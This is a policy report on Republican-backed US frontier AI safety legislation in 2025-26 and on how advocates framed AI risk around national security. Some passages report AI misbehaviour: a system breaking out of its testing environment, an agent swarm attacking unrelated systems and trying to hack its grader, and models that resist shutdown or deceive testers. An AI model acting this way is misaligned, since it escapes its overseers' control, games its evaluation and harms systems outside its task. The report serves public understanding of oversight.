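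In exchange, Obernolte wanted federal law to displace, or preempt, state laws on how companies develop AI. The draft bill would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. States could still regulate how models are used, for example by banning landlords from screening tenants with a biased program, but they could not enforce a law requiring a safety plan before training. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards.

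Supporters of preemption argued that fifty sets of state rules would burden developers without making anyone safer. Opponents replied that Congress rarely updates a law, so a modest federal standard could block better state ones. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety advocacy group, praised the draft for addressing loss of control but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because of preemption. Neither Steinhauser nor Bullock disputed Obernolte's view that catastrophic risk was real.

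On 23 July Obernolte introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, called it unusual for Congress to turn a draft into a bill in seven weeks. The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to a statement from Trahan's office carried by Capitol Releases. The sponsors had also narrowed the preemption clause, and several groups welcomed the changes. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, said in an endorsement also carried by Capitol Releases that he hoped for a competitive market of verifiers the government could rely on.

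In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the bill's Republican sponsors gave different reasons for supporting it. Obernolte said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers "clear rules of the road". Scott Franklin of Florida liked that it covered only a handful of companies and spared startups from red tape. He said it based coverage on research and development spending, which could bring in a laboratory that raises billions of dollars before it has a product to sell. A revenue test alone would miss such a laboratory. Erin Houchin of Indiana pointed to an incident that week in which an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment, and said such events "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

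By December Trahan had a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's name on it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the new version would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte had presented the original as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules, so the loss of preemption probably helps explain his absence. Trahan said the two were still talking.

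### Nathaniel Moran and the kill switch

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, worked with Lieu on a much simpler proposal. It would require frontier models to have a "kill switch" that a person could activate, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down.

A foreign government running a stolen copy of a model can ignore a shutdown order, and so can anyone who has downloaded a model's published weights. A kill switch is most useful when the model is still on its developer's own computers and has started doing something the developer didn't intend. Moran's bill therefore addresses the danger that Vance left out when he compared AI to a sword. It would work best alongside tests of the kind Hawley proposed, which look for models that resist being shut down.

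Moran's choice of department is also surprising. Trump first promised to cancel Biden's AI order after accusing that department's secretary of using AI against Americans' political speech. Some Republicans still distrust its cybersecurity agency, and their objections have helped delay the renewal of a law on sharing cyber threat information. Republican control of the department in 2026 may have made it easier to trust, but the next Democratic president would also inherit any power Moran gave it.

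Moran has made a political case as well as a technical one. In an op-ed that Hashim and colleagues summarise, he argued that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. Solender reported that the September warnings from AI company employees had revived bipartisan proposals such as Moran's, but his had not reached a floor vote when the House left for its recess.

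### Celeste Maloy and the states

Celeste Maloy of Utah backed the strongest bill, the SAFE AI Act. She released an outline of it on 19 November 2026 with Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and a discussion draft followed within weeks. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy said companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before powerful systems are widely used. She wanted clear rules, outside checks on the companies' work, and "room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own".

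Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Dario Amodei had asked in September for outside evaluators with similar access, but he would have kept the arrangement voluntary until governments acted. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable when their models' unintended actions harmed other people.

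The draft's most radical provision would let CAISI make a company limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or the resources it puts into building them, and require "meaningful human oversight" of the work. Hashim and colleagues pointed out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors without people. When Lutnick renamed the testing institute CAISI in June 2025, he promised that it would no longer regulate. The draft, which Maloy supports, would give it more power over AI companies than Biden sought for it.

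The bill's weak point is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. A model that a company begins training when the bill passes could be on sale, and already out of date, before the standards applied to it.

Maloy's defence of state power is an old Republican argument that the party's leaders had mostly abandoned on AI. Jacobs described the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", almost the reverse of Carson's complaint about Obernolte's draft. Hashim and colleagues considered three frontier bills serious and counted this as the only bipartisan one, though Maloy was its only Republican.

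### John Thune's talks with Amy Klobuchar

John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader, has more influence than any of these sponsors over whether a bill gets a vote. In September 2026 he was negotiating one with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Cruz was also taking part. Thune and Klobuchar had worked together on an AI accountability bill that cleared committee in the previous Congress.

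*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who called the bill the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". In 2023 he had complained of "Terminator-style fearmongering" and doubted that security concerns deserved new regulation at all. By 2026 he chaired the Commerce Committee and was helping to write a law about one of those concerns. This was a considerable change, though his description of the bill still left out any danger of a system acting against its owner.

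A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators disagreed over how far to go. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had publicly raised concerns. Roll Call reported that she was outside the negotiations and opposed displacing state laws if the federal standard was weak. She also wanted independent testing. Republican John Barrasso of Wyoming, the majority whip, didn't think any proposal was ready for a vote. Thune said he would see "if it gets any traction". The text was still secret in mid-September.

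### Four reasons that point to different laws

The Republicans behind these bills agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe but disagreed about why the government should step in and whom to trust.

Hawley distrusts technology companies, so he would give the government their code and weights. Obernolte and Franklin worry more about the cost of regulation, so they would rely on private auditors and a single set of federal rules. Cruz, Houchin and Romney's co-sponsors emphasised national security, the argument most likely to win over a Republican who dislikes regulation. Maloy wants states to remain free to act, which conflicts directly with Obernolte's plan.

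The sponsors even disagreed about secrecy. Hawley wanted classified tests, while Trahan praised the FRONTIER Act for keeping responsibility in the Commerce Department, "out in the open", rather than in the national security agencies. A Republican who supports AI rules for security reasons might well prefer Hawley's version.

| Bill | Republican sponsor | Duties imposed | Effect on state laws | Status in December 2026 |
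|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Hawley | Take part in Energy Department tests; hand over code, data and weights on request | No clause on state laws | Not passed; sponsors were still asking for a vote in September |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, as introduced | Obernolte, with Franklin and Houchin | Safety frameworks, independent audits, incident reports | Blocks some state laws on AI development for three years | Not passed; Trahan has moved to a revised version |
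| FRONTIER Act, revised | None | Independent verification; government can block dangerous models | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Trahan still in talks with Obernolte |
| Kill-switch bill | Nathaniel Moran | Build in a kill switch; obey shutdown orders | No effect reported | Not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Maloy | Government tests before use; federal standards; possible limits on the pace of development | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Discussion draft |
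| Thune–Klobuchar bill | Thune, with Cruz | Undisclosed | In dispute | No public text by mid-September |

These lawmakers did not avoid terms their party had attacked. Obernolte used "catastrophic risk" in his press release, Hawley wrote "existential threats to humanity" into a bill, and Maloy co-sponsored a proposal whose announcement called it "AI safety legislation". This suggests that the phrases had not become too partisan for Republicans to use.

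### Few sponsors and no laws

This is a very small group. At least nine Republicans took part in these efforts in 2025 and 2026, a little over 3% of the roughly 270 in Congress: Senators Hawley, Blackburn, Thune and Cruz, and Representatives Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin, Moran and Maloy. Two of the five original co-sponsors of H.R. 9925 were Republicans, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). After Republican senators' weekly policy lunch on 15 September, in the middle of the national alarm about AI, several said they had not discussed its regulation in any depth.

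The nine include Senate majority leader John Thune, the chairman of the committee that handles most Senate AI bills and a member of the House leadership. Their rank gives the group more influence than nine ordinary members would have, but it hasn't produced a law. Thune did not bring a bill to the floor, and House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would take no action before its six-week recess. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. AI bills therefore won committee approval fairly often but stalled afterwards.

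House Republican leaders wanted something different from Obernolte. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the majority leader, said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation. He supported preemption but complained mainly about "bad local policies" that hold back innovation, which gives little reason to regulate frontier models beyond stopping states from regulating.

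Democrats were divided as well. On the day Obernolte and Trahan published their draft, three Democrats who led a House commission on AI said it did "not meet the enormity of the moment". One of them was Lieu, who had led the 2024 task force with Obernolte. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation also opposed preemption, and Carson's group had advertised against it in Trahan's home state. Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam, both Democrats, continued to support Trahan. In September Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, cited her work as an example of what his party was doing on AI. Industry groups also had complaints about the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

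Some of this opposition was about timing. Lieu said in June that his commission would give Jeffries a framework "for when Democrats are in control next year". A Democrat who expected to win the House in November had little reason to accept preemption in the summer. Sponsors face a similar problem in the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes and Republicans hold 53 seats. Even if every Republican agreed, Thune would need at least seven senators from outside his party.

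The dispute over state laws did not follow party lines outside Washington either. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress on 16 June to remove preemption from the draft. These legislators chose to sign, so the letter doesn't show how many others agree with them. But 48% of the signatories were Republicans, which suggests that support for letting states regulate AI is not limited to Democrats.

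By December the leading frontier bills had all dropped their provisions overriding stronger state laws. This removed the main Democratic objection, but also what Scalise had wanted. Maloy was the only Republican sponsor left on any of the bills. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before this session ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced under the Democrats.

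## Reframing safety as national security and competition with China

Mitt Romney limited his licensing bill of December 2024 to biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers. That winter, many advocates outside Congress were narrowing their case in the same way. They still wanted the government to test frontier models, but to appeal to a different audience, they talked less about "AI safety" and more about stolen technology, terrorists and China.

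### Why advocates changed the argument

AE Studio, a technology company that researches alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), described its use of the new approach in *Making a conservative case for alignment* in November 2024. Its staff had spent months pitching Republicans in case Trump won, including people on the House AI task force, senior congressional staff and think tank researchers. They started with basics, such as how little developers understand about what happens inside their models, then brought up security holes at the leading AI companies and China's theft of American technology. According to AE Studio, people who understood these points began suggesting measures themselves, including more money for the AI Safety Institute.

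The company asked lawmakers for a research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which was easier for Republicans to accept than new rules. It acknowledged that it does the kind of research it wanted the government to fund. It reported success but gave no names and didn't say how many meetings it held, so its account is weak evidence that the pitch would work elsewhere.

AE Studio also thought the movement had the wrong messengers. Fewer than 2% of the effective altruists and alignment researchers it had surveyed earlier that year identified as conservative. AE Studio wanted genuine conservatives to make the case, and warned others against "feigning allegiance".

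Others gave similar advice. *Aligning AI Safety Projects with a Republican Administration*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that national security, closely followed by economic interests, would dominate any AI regulation for the next four years. In Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, Dean Ball, who later advised Trump on AI, told safety advocates that they were too quick to assume that the promise to repeal Biden's order meant Republicans would leave AI entirely alone.

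*AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, which Leicht wrote after Vance's Paris speech, was more pessimistic. In 2023, he argued, politicians knew little about AI and welcomed expert briefings. An advocate could talk to a conservative about national security and to a liberal about reining in large technology companies. By 2025 politicians thought they understood the subject, and Republicans associated safety with Biden. However good the new argument was, Leicht expected them to think, "wait, but isn't this exactly what the other guys wanted last year". An aide could also find out in one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, the California safety bill. Democrats had not adopted the cause either. They had not campaigned on AI regulation and said little when Vance disowned safety in Paris, so advocates were being hurt by their association with a party that was doing little for them.

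### New wording from the same organisations

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, changed its message the most. *AISN #45* (2024), the center's review of that year, gave its mission as reducing "societal-scale risks from AI". Its lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, had co-sponsored SB 1047 and helped win $10 million for the AI Safety Institute. The review listed unions, artists and the National Organization for Women among the bill's supporters, a coalition unlikely to reassure Republicans.

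A few months later the Action Fund sent the Trump administration its advice on the AI Action Plan, organised under nonproliferation, deterrence and competitiveness. These headings came from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by the center's founder Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI* summarises the Action Fund's requests for tighter export controls on AI chips, offensive cyber capabilities to deter rivals from risky AI projects, more American chip factories, and secure supplies of drones and robots.

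The reframing changed some policy proposals as well as their wording. The group that had lobbied for the AI Safety Institute's budget now suggested "potentially repositioning" it to focus on enforcing export controls, which would have left less time for testing American models. But under the heading of deterrence, the group also asked for stronger reporting requirements for developers of frontier models. This would have revived a duty from Biden's order, which the group now listed next to a call for better intelligence on foreign AI.

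On its website, the CAIS Action Fund says it advocates policies that "maintain U.S. leadership in AI" and protect against related security threats. On the same page, it asks donors to help "reduce global-scale risk from artificial intelligence". According to the Action Fund's *Joining the ASAP Coalition*, it has also joined a drive to make American science ten times faster by 2030, led by Senators Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich, two of Schumer's partners on AI in 2023. People who fear that AI is developing too quickly do not usually campaign for acceleration, but the Action Fund presented the drive as a way to lead in safe science.

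Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had less to change, because it talked about innovation from the start. Carson and Gastfriend launched the group in *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (2024) with a promise to "safeguard the public while fostering innovation". Axios' *New approach to regulating AI* (2024) reported that they wanted the government to adapt rules from finance, cybersecurity and nuclear energy. Their case for regulation did not rely on a foreign enemy.

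Within days of Trump's replacement order, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was preparing for a different audience. *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next* said ARI expected the AI Safety Institute to get "at the very least, a new name" that stressed innovation and American leadership. ARI also warned that closing the institute would harm American industry as well as the public. The institute was renamed that June. By July 2026, Carson was promoting chip export controls by warning that America's lead in AI was "at risk" (*Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*).

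The reference entry *Alliance for Secure AI* describes the group's founder, Brendan Steinhauser, as an early organiser of the Tea Party, the conservative movement that rose against Barack Obama's policies. Its communications director, Peyton Hornberger, promotes guardrails that "protect U.S. security and democratic values", according to a speaker biography published by the Center for Assurance Research and Engineering at George Mason University. But Hornberger gave a broader account in Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, dividing the movement's concerns into immediate harms, such as chatbots that worsen mental health crises, and long-term or existential risks.

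### Republican messengers and paired committees

Advocates also looked for people whom Republicans already trusted. In September 2025 Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, wrote to Congress with Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative think tank. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025), called advanced chips "the jet engines of the modern economy". That autumn ARI gathered former security officials to support the GAIN AI Act, including Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*).

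Conservatives also founded groups. Brad Littlejohn, who helped start the Alliance for a Better Future in March 2026, wrote in *Fighting for a Better Future* that conservative AI policy had been "virtually non-existent" until recently. The group campaigns for AI laws and, above all, children's safety online.

Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, set up one super PAC to support Republicans, called Defending Our Values, and another to support Democrats, called Jobs and Democracy. Both groups are tied to Public First Action, the nonprofit that Anthropic funded. A third committee, Public First, is nonpartisan. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on campaign advertising but must name their donors.

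The Republican committee used the security argument when it advertised for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who wants to restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the committee spent roughly $250,000 on Ricketts and a good deal more in House primaries in Texas. The Democratic committee spent heavily on Alex Bores, a New York candidate known for supporting AI safety rules, who lost his primary. The same network ran both committees' campaigns, which focused on China for Republican voters and safeguards for Democratic voters.

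The Democratic committee had more money than the Republican one. In its July filing, it reported receiving nearly $10 million from Public First Action during the quarter and ended June with about $1.3 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The Republican committee's balance fell from about $1.3 million at the end of March to nearly $315,000. The industry's committee still had $31 million for the midterms.

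Public First Action's funding was a weakness. The group said in June that it had raised $80 million, and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first $20 million. The other $60 million or so came from donors the nonprofit does not have to name. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* objected that the group was passing money from undisclosed donors to committees whose donors are supposed to be public. Even Anthropic's known support was awkward for a Republican candidate, because Trump had ordered agencies to stop using its products.

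### Three arguments for the same test

Suppose a company gives a new model to government testers a month before release, and the testers find that it can guide a novice through growing a dangerous pathogen. Advocates have defended this kind of test in three ways, and each leads to a different response.

Someone trying to prevent catastrophe cares about deaths, whoever causes them, and would want the company to fix the model or withhold it. That person would also want testers to check whether the model deceives them or can copy itself, since a disaster might happen without a terrorist. The Center for AI Safety took this approach in 2024, when it published a test of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons knowledge.

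A security official asks who could get hold of a model, and might respond by guarding its weights against Chinese theft, checking customers' identities and keeping the findings secret. The official may also want to know whether Chinese models have the same capabilities. The House committee on China wrote that CAISI, the renamed testing institute, had a role in "understanding, predicting, and preparing for" risks from Chinese AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, similarly presented managing AI risks as a way "to drive American leadership".

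The commercial argument for AI safety testing is that it earns customers' trust. A hospital or regional bank cannot design its own tests for an AI system, so it may put off buying one. The Federation of American Scientists made this case for the AI Safety Institute, saying its voluntary standards would help in "de-risking adoption". Companies liked the argument, and in 2024 ARI and a technology trade group led more than 45 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, in asking Congress to establish the institute in law. But the argument does little to justify testing whether a system could help someone make a pathogen, because a bank cares mainly about errors and leaked customer records.

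All three groups can therefore support a testing body while disagreeing about what it should test, who should see the results and whether a bad result should stop a release, so advocates who win the argument about security get only part of what they wanted.

### What Congress and the administration kept

CAISI continued testing under the label of national security, and members of both parties introduced bills in the House and Senate to establish it in law. But the Federation of American Scientists called CAISI's funding precarious and put its budget at roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's. The advocates' message may have contributed to this outcome, but it is hard to say how much, since the administration had its own reasons to study weapons and Chinese models.

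Congress went further in its annual defence law, the National Defense Authorization Act. The House passed the final text by 312 votes to 112 on 10 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Passes $901 Billion Defense Policy Authorization Bill* (2025), and Trump signed it on 18 December. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, went through its AI provisions. They include:

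- a framework for assessing the Defense Department's major AI systems, with testing procedures and security requirements
- guidance from the National Security Agency on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states
- a ban on the Chinese company DeepSeek's models across the Defense Department
- a committee of senior defence officials to plan for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that could do most work requiring human thought

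The testing provisions cover systems the government uses. They do not achieve the advocates' main aim, which was to make companies such as OpenAI submit models for testing before selling them to the public.

### Chip controls as a safety measure

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and very few companies can design or make them. A government that controls the sale of chips can therefore limit who builds the most dangerous systems. The CAIS Action Fund called this nonproliferation, a word borrowed from nuclear policy. Its *Action Fund Policy Priorities* proposed a registry of cutting-edge chips, as well as hardware that would stop the chips working in unauthorised countries.

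Chip controls can also support safety by preserving the American lead. If American companies are a year ahead, they can spend three months testing a model and still be first. This partly answers David Sacks's warning that a slowdown would hand the lead to China, but nothing obliges companies to use their lead for testing.

The first attempt at new export controls failed. The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under an arms embargo. Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop it, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*. The Senate passed its defence bill with the measure in it on 9 October 2025 (LaRoss, 2025, *Senate passes investment, export control measures in defense bill*). By 3 December negotiators had left it out of the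 final text, a victory for Nvidia and the White House.

Both sides in that fight said they were competing with China. Banks wanted to keep the chips away from Chinese companies, while Sacks wanted to sell American chips widely so that other countries would rely on them. Conservative opinion was also split. In *GAIN or Lose act?*, Americans for Prosperity, the free-market group whose foundation had sued over Biden's order, called the bill "protectionism dressed up as national security." *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* (2025), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argued that the bill would weaken American chipmakers without improving security.

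In 2026 the supporters of controls did much better. House Foreign Affairs Committee members advanced versions of three chip bills with strong support from both parties, and in July the Senate's negotiators added all three to the next defence bill, according to a news report carried by Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them. His was the last approval they needed, Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported:

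- The AI Overwatch Act would stop American companies selling chips of the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and address Chinese companies' use of such chips in overseas data centres.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require tracking of advanced AI chips sent abroad, to catch smuggling.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the Dutch and Japanese machines that make advanced chips.

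Elizabeth Warren, one of the Senate's most liberal Democrats, backs all three. Congress had not passed the package by 4 December, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years. This is the clearest legislative success for a measure that safety groups support, although Banks and other opponents of China would probably have pursued it without those groups.

### The missing risk

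None of the three chip bills would reduce the danger of an American company losing control of its own model. CAISI's task list and the Action Fund's priorities don't address that danger either. The Action Fund's priorities cover whistleblowers, checks on the customers of AI developers and cyber attacks by "malicious actors", but not a system that acts against its maker's wishes.

The omission follows from the argument, because security officials are used to looking for an enemy and uncontrolled AI might not involve one. AE Studio tried to solve this problem by describing uncontrolled AI as a threat to American sovereignty, no less serious than an AI built in China. Congress has come closest to that idea with the defence law's committee on AGI. Its members must assess threats and write policies to reduce risks from future systems, but they must also track the progress of America's adversaries.

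### Whether the security argument feeds the race

Critics worry that safety advocates who talk about beating China help people who want to develop AI faster. The industry already makes the same argument. In Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, a spokesman for the super PAC opposing Bores responded to a question about safeguards for jobs, children and privacy by asking who should control the technology, "The United States or China?"

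The Pentagon's AI strategy gives the worry some support. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" and calls for officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. Banks used similar language about chips in June 2026, telling an audience that in a war "you don't give your enemy your best weapons" (Office of Senator Jim Banks). China denounced the chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Each side can then cite the other's reaction as a reason to hurry, which makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach.

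Advocates reply that the race exists whatever they say about it. AE Studio argued that the United States should lead in AI control as well as capability, and that winning a race to build an uncontrollable system would be no victory. This is a good argument, but it persuades only people who think a system might escape its owner's control, so a group that leaves loss of control out of its lobbying omits the premise the argument depends on.

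### Closed agencies and doubts about sincerity

Security officials also work in secret. A committee of defence officials can plan for AGI without the scrutiny a civilian agency would face, and Kraus warned that the Defense Department might carry out its testing framework less cautiously than Congress intended. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, has set up a "Barrier Removal Board" to target anything that slows AI down. Advocates fought to keep the main testing body in the Commerce Department, and Congress increased its oversight of autonomous weapons in the same law, but neither gives the public a right to see test results.

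Leicht argued that lawmakers would notice if the head of "AI security" asked Congress for what the head of "AI safety" had wanted the year before. He thought advocates had to change their agenda before they changed its name, and that adding export controls to the old demands had not removed their political baggage. Some groups' publications make it easy to see why lawmakers might be suspicious. The American Security Foundation, whose sister organisation promises to confront threats to national security, lists an "AI safety communications hub" among the projects it wants to fund.

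Security was part of the case for AI safety all along. Biden's order covered biological and cyber weapons, and the Center for AI Safety was measuring those dangers before the election. Advocates can talk about security and still be open about larger worries. In May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Steinhauser and Steve Bannon, asked him to have the government test and approve the most powerful models before release, Axios reported. Biden's order had never given the government that power. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for AI regulation for years, also signed the request, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*.

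## The case for stating catastrophic risk plainly to both parties

Some groups run ads about China for Republicans and about safeguards for Democrats. The Future of Life Institute, Jason Van Beek's employer, has become the main organiser of a different strategy, which is to give both parties the same reason for concern. It tells the public that advanced AI could escape human control and threaten human survival, and asks conservatives and progressives to sign the same text. It looks for speakers varied enough that the cause doesn't appear to belong to either party.

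### Why supporters prefer candour

Supporters think voters are already worried, so politicians need encouragement more than persuasion. The institute released a poll alongside its campaign against superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. In the headline of its press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), it said Americans "Don't Want It". Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, hoped both parties would see AI as "a central issue going into the midterms", according to Curi's *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (2026).

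But apart from the viral warnings, the worries Curi listed were about jobs, the environment, the cost of living, mental health and children. A voter who fears losing a job may welcome a slowdown without believing that an AI system could escape control. Public worry therefore helps advocates less than it seems to, at least when they ask for rules to prevent such an escape.

Supporters also fear that euphemisms will lead to the wrong law, because rules against theft and terrorism do little when a company loses control of its own agents. This kind of loss of control had already occurred on a small scale by September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Dario Amodei, 2026) describes the worst case, which Amodei named after OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried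 to hack the program that was grading them. They did little economic damage and hurt nobody, and no foreign adversary was involved.

Another argument for candor is trust. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, told Curi that officials should promise to "make safety as important as innovation". She expected Democrats who said so, and whom voters trusted, to "turn the tide" in the election. That gives one party a reason to be candid, and it could easily make the subject more partisan. Leicht's warning that aides can look up an advocate's record is a better argument, since someone who has always stated their fear in public has nothing to hide.

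The strategy also depends on party cues. If people judge a cause by who holds it, a text signed by Donald Trump's former strategist and Barack Obama's national security adviser gives them no partisan signal. But this works only if voters notice both names, and a current president can reach many more people than a former adviser.

### The superintelligence statement

The institute published its statement on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Signatories asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". They did not say how to measure either condition.

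The best-known conservatives on the list were Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also named Paolo Benanti, the Pope's adviser on AI, and the former national security officials Mike Mullen and Susan Rice. Transformer's publisher receives money from the institute. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who founded modern AI, signed as well. The statement gathered more than 50,000 signatures, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

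Few of the famous signatories faced an election. The politicians highlighted in the Future of Life Institute's newsletter included seven former members of Congress, from both parties. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders, the Vermont independent, was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He did so more than ten months after the statement appeared. No leading Republican in office had called for a ban before him, even though Bannon and Beck had signed the statement.

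The institute then tried to turn the list into an organisation. In early January 2026 about 90 people met in a New Orleans hotel without knowing who else had been invited. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) described church leaders and conservative academics sitting next to union representatives, and people who had drafted Sanders to run for president in the same room as pro-Trump commentators. Their Pro-Human AI Declaration came out on 4 March with more than thirty principles in five groups. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) listed the groups as human control, concentration of power, the protection of human experience, liberty, and corporate accountability.

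Like Biden's order, the declaration combines the risk of losing human control with several other concerns. Biden added racial equity, which Republicans already associated with Democrats. Churches, unions and populists in both parties share the New Orleans group's complaints about large technology companies, which makes a partisan reaction less likely. But people can also join the coalition over those complaints without caring much about catastrophe.

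Local events don't always have this political mix. At an event run by Humans First, another group campaigning against AI companies, Spitfire News found an audience that seemed to lean liberal and three speakers with backgrounds in left-wing organising. Joe Allen, a Trump voter who used to report for Bannon's programme, helped organise the event but sat in the back corner and didn't speak.

### The warnings from inside the laboratories

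The July 2026 letter from laboratory employees had 1,171 signatories, according to its website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They warned that AI might soon speed up its own development until nobody could understand or control the results.

On 8 September, after the summer's disclosures of hacking by AI companies' own models, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and he accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (Associated Press, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet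 (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

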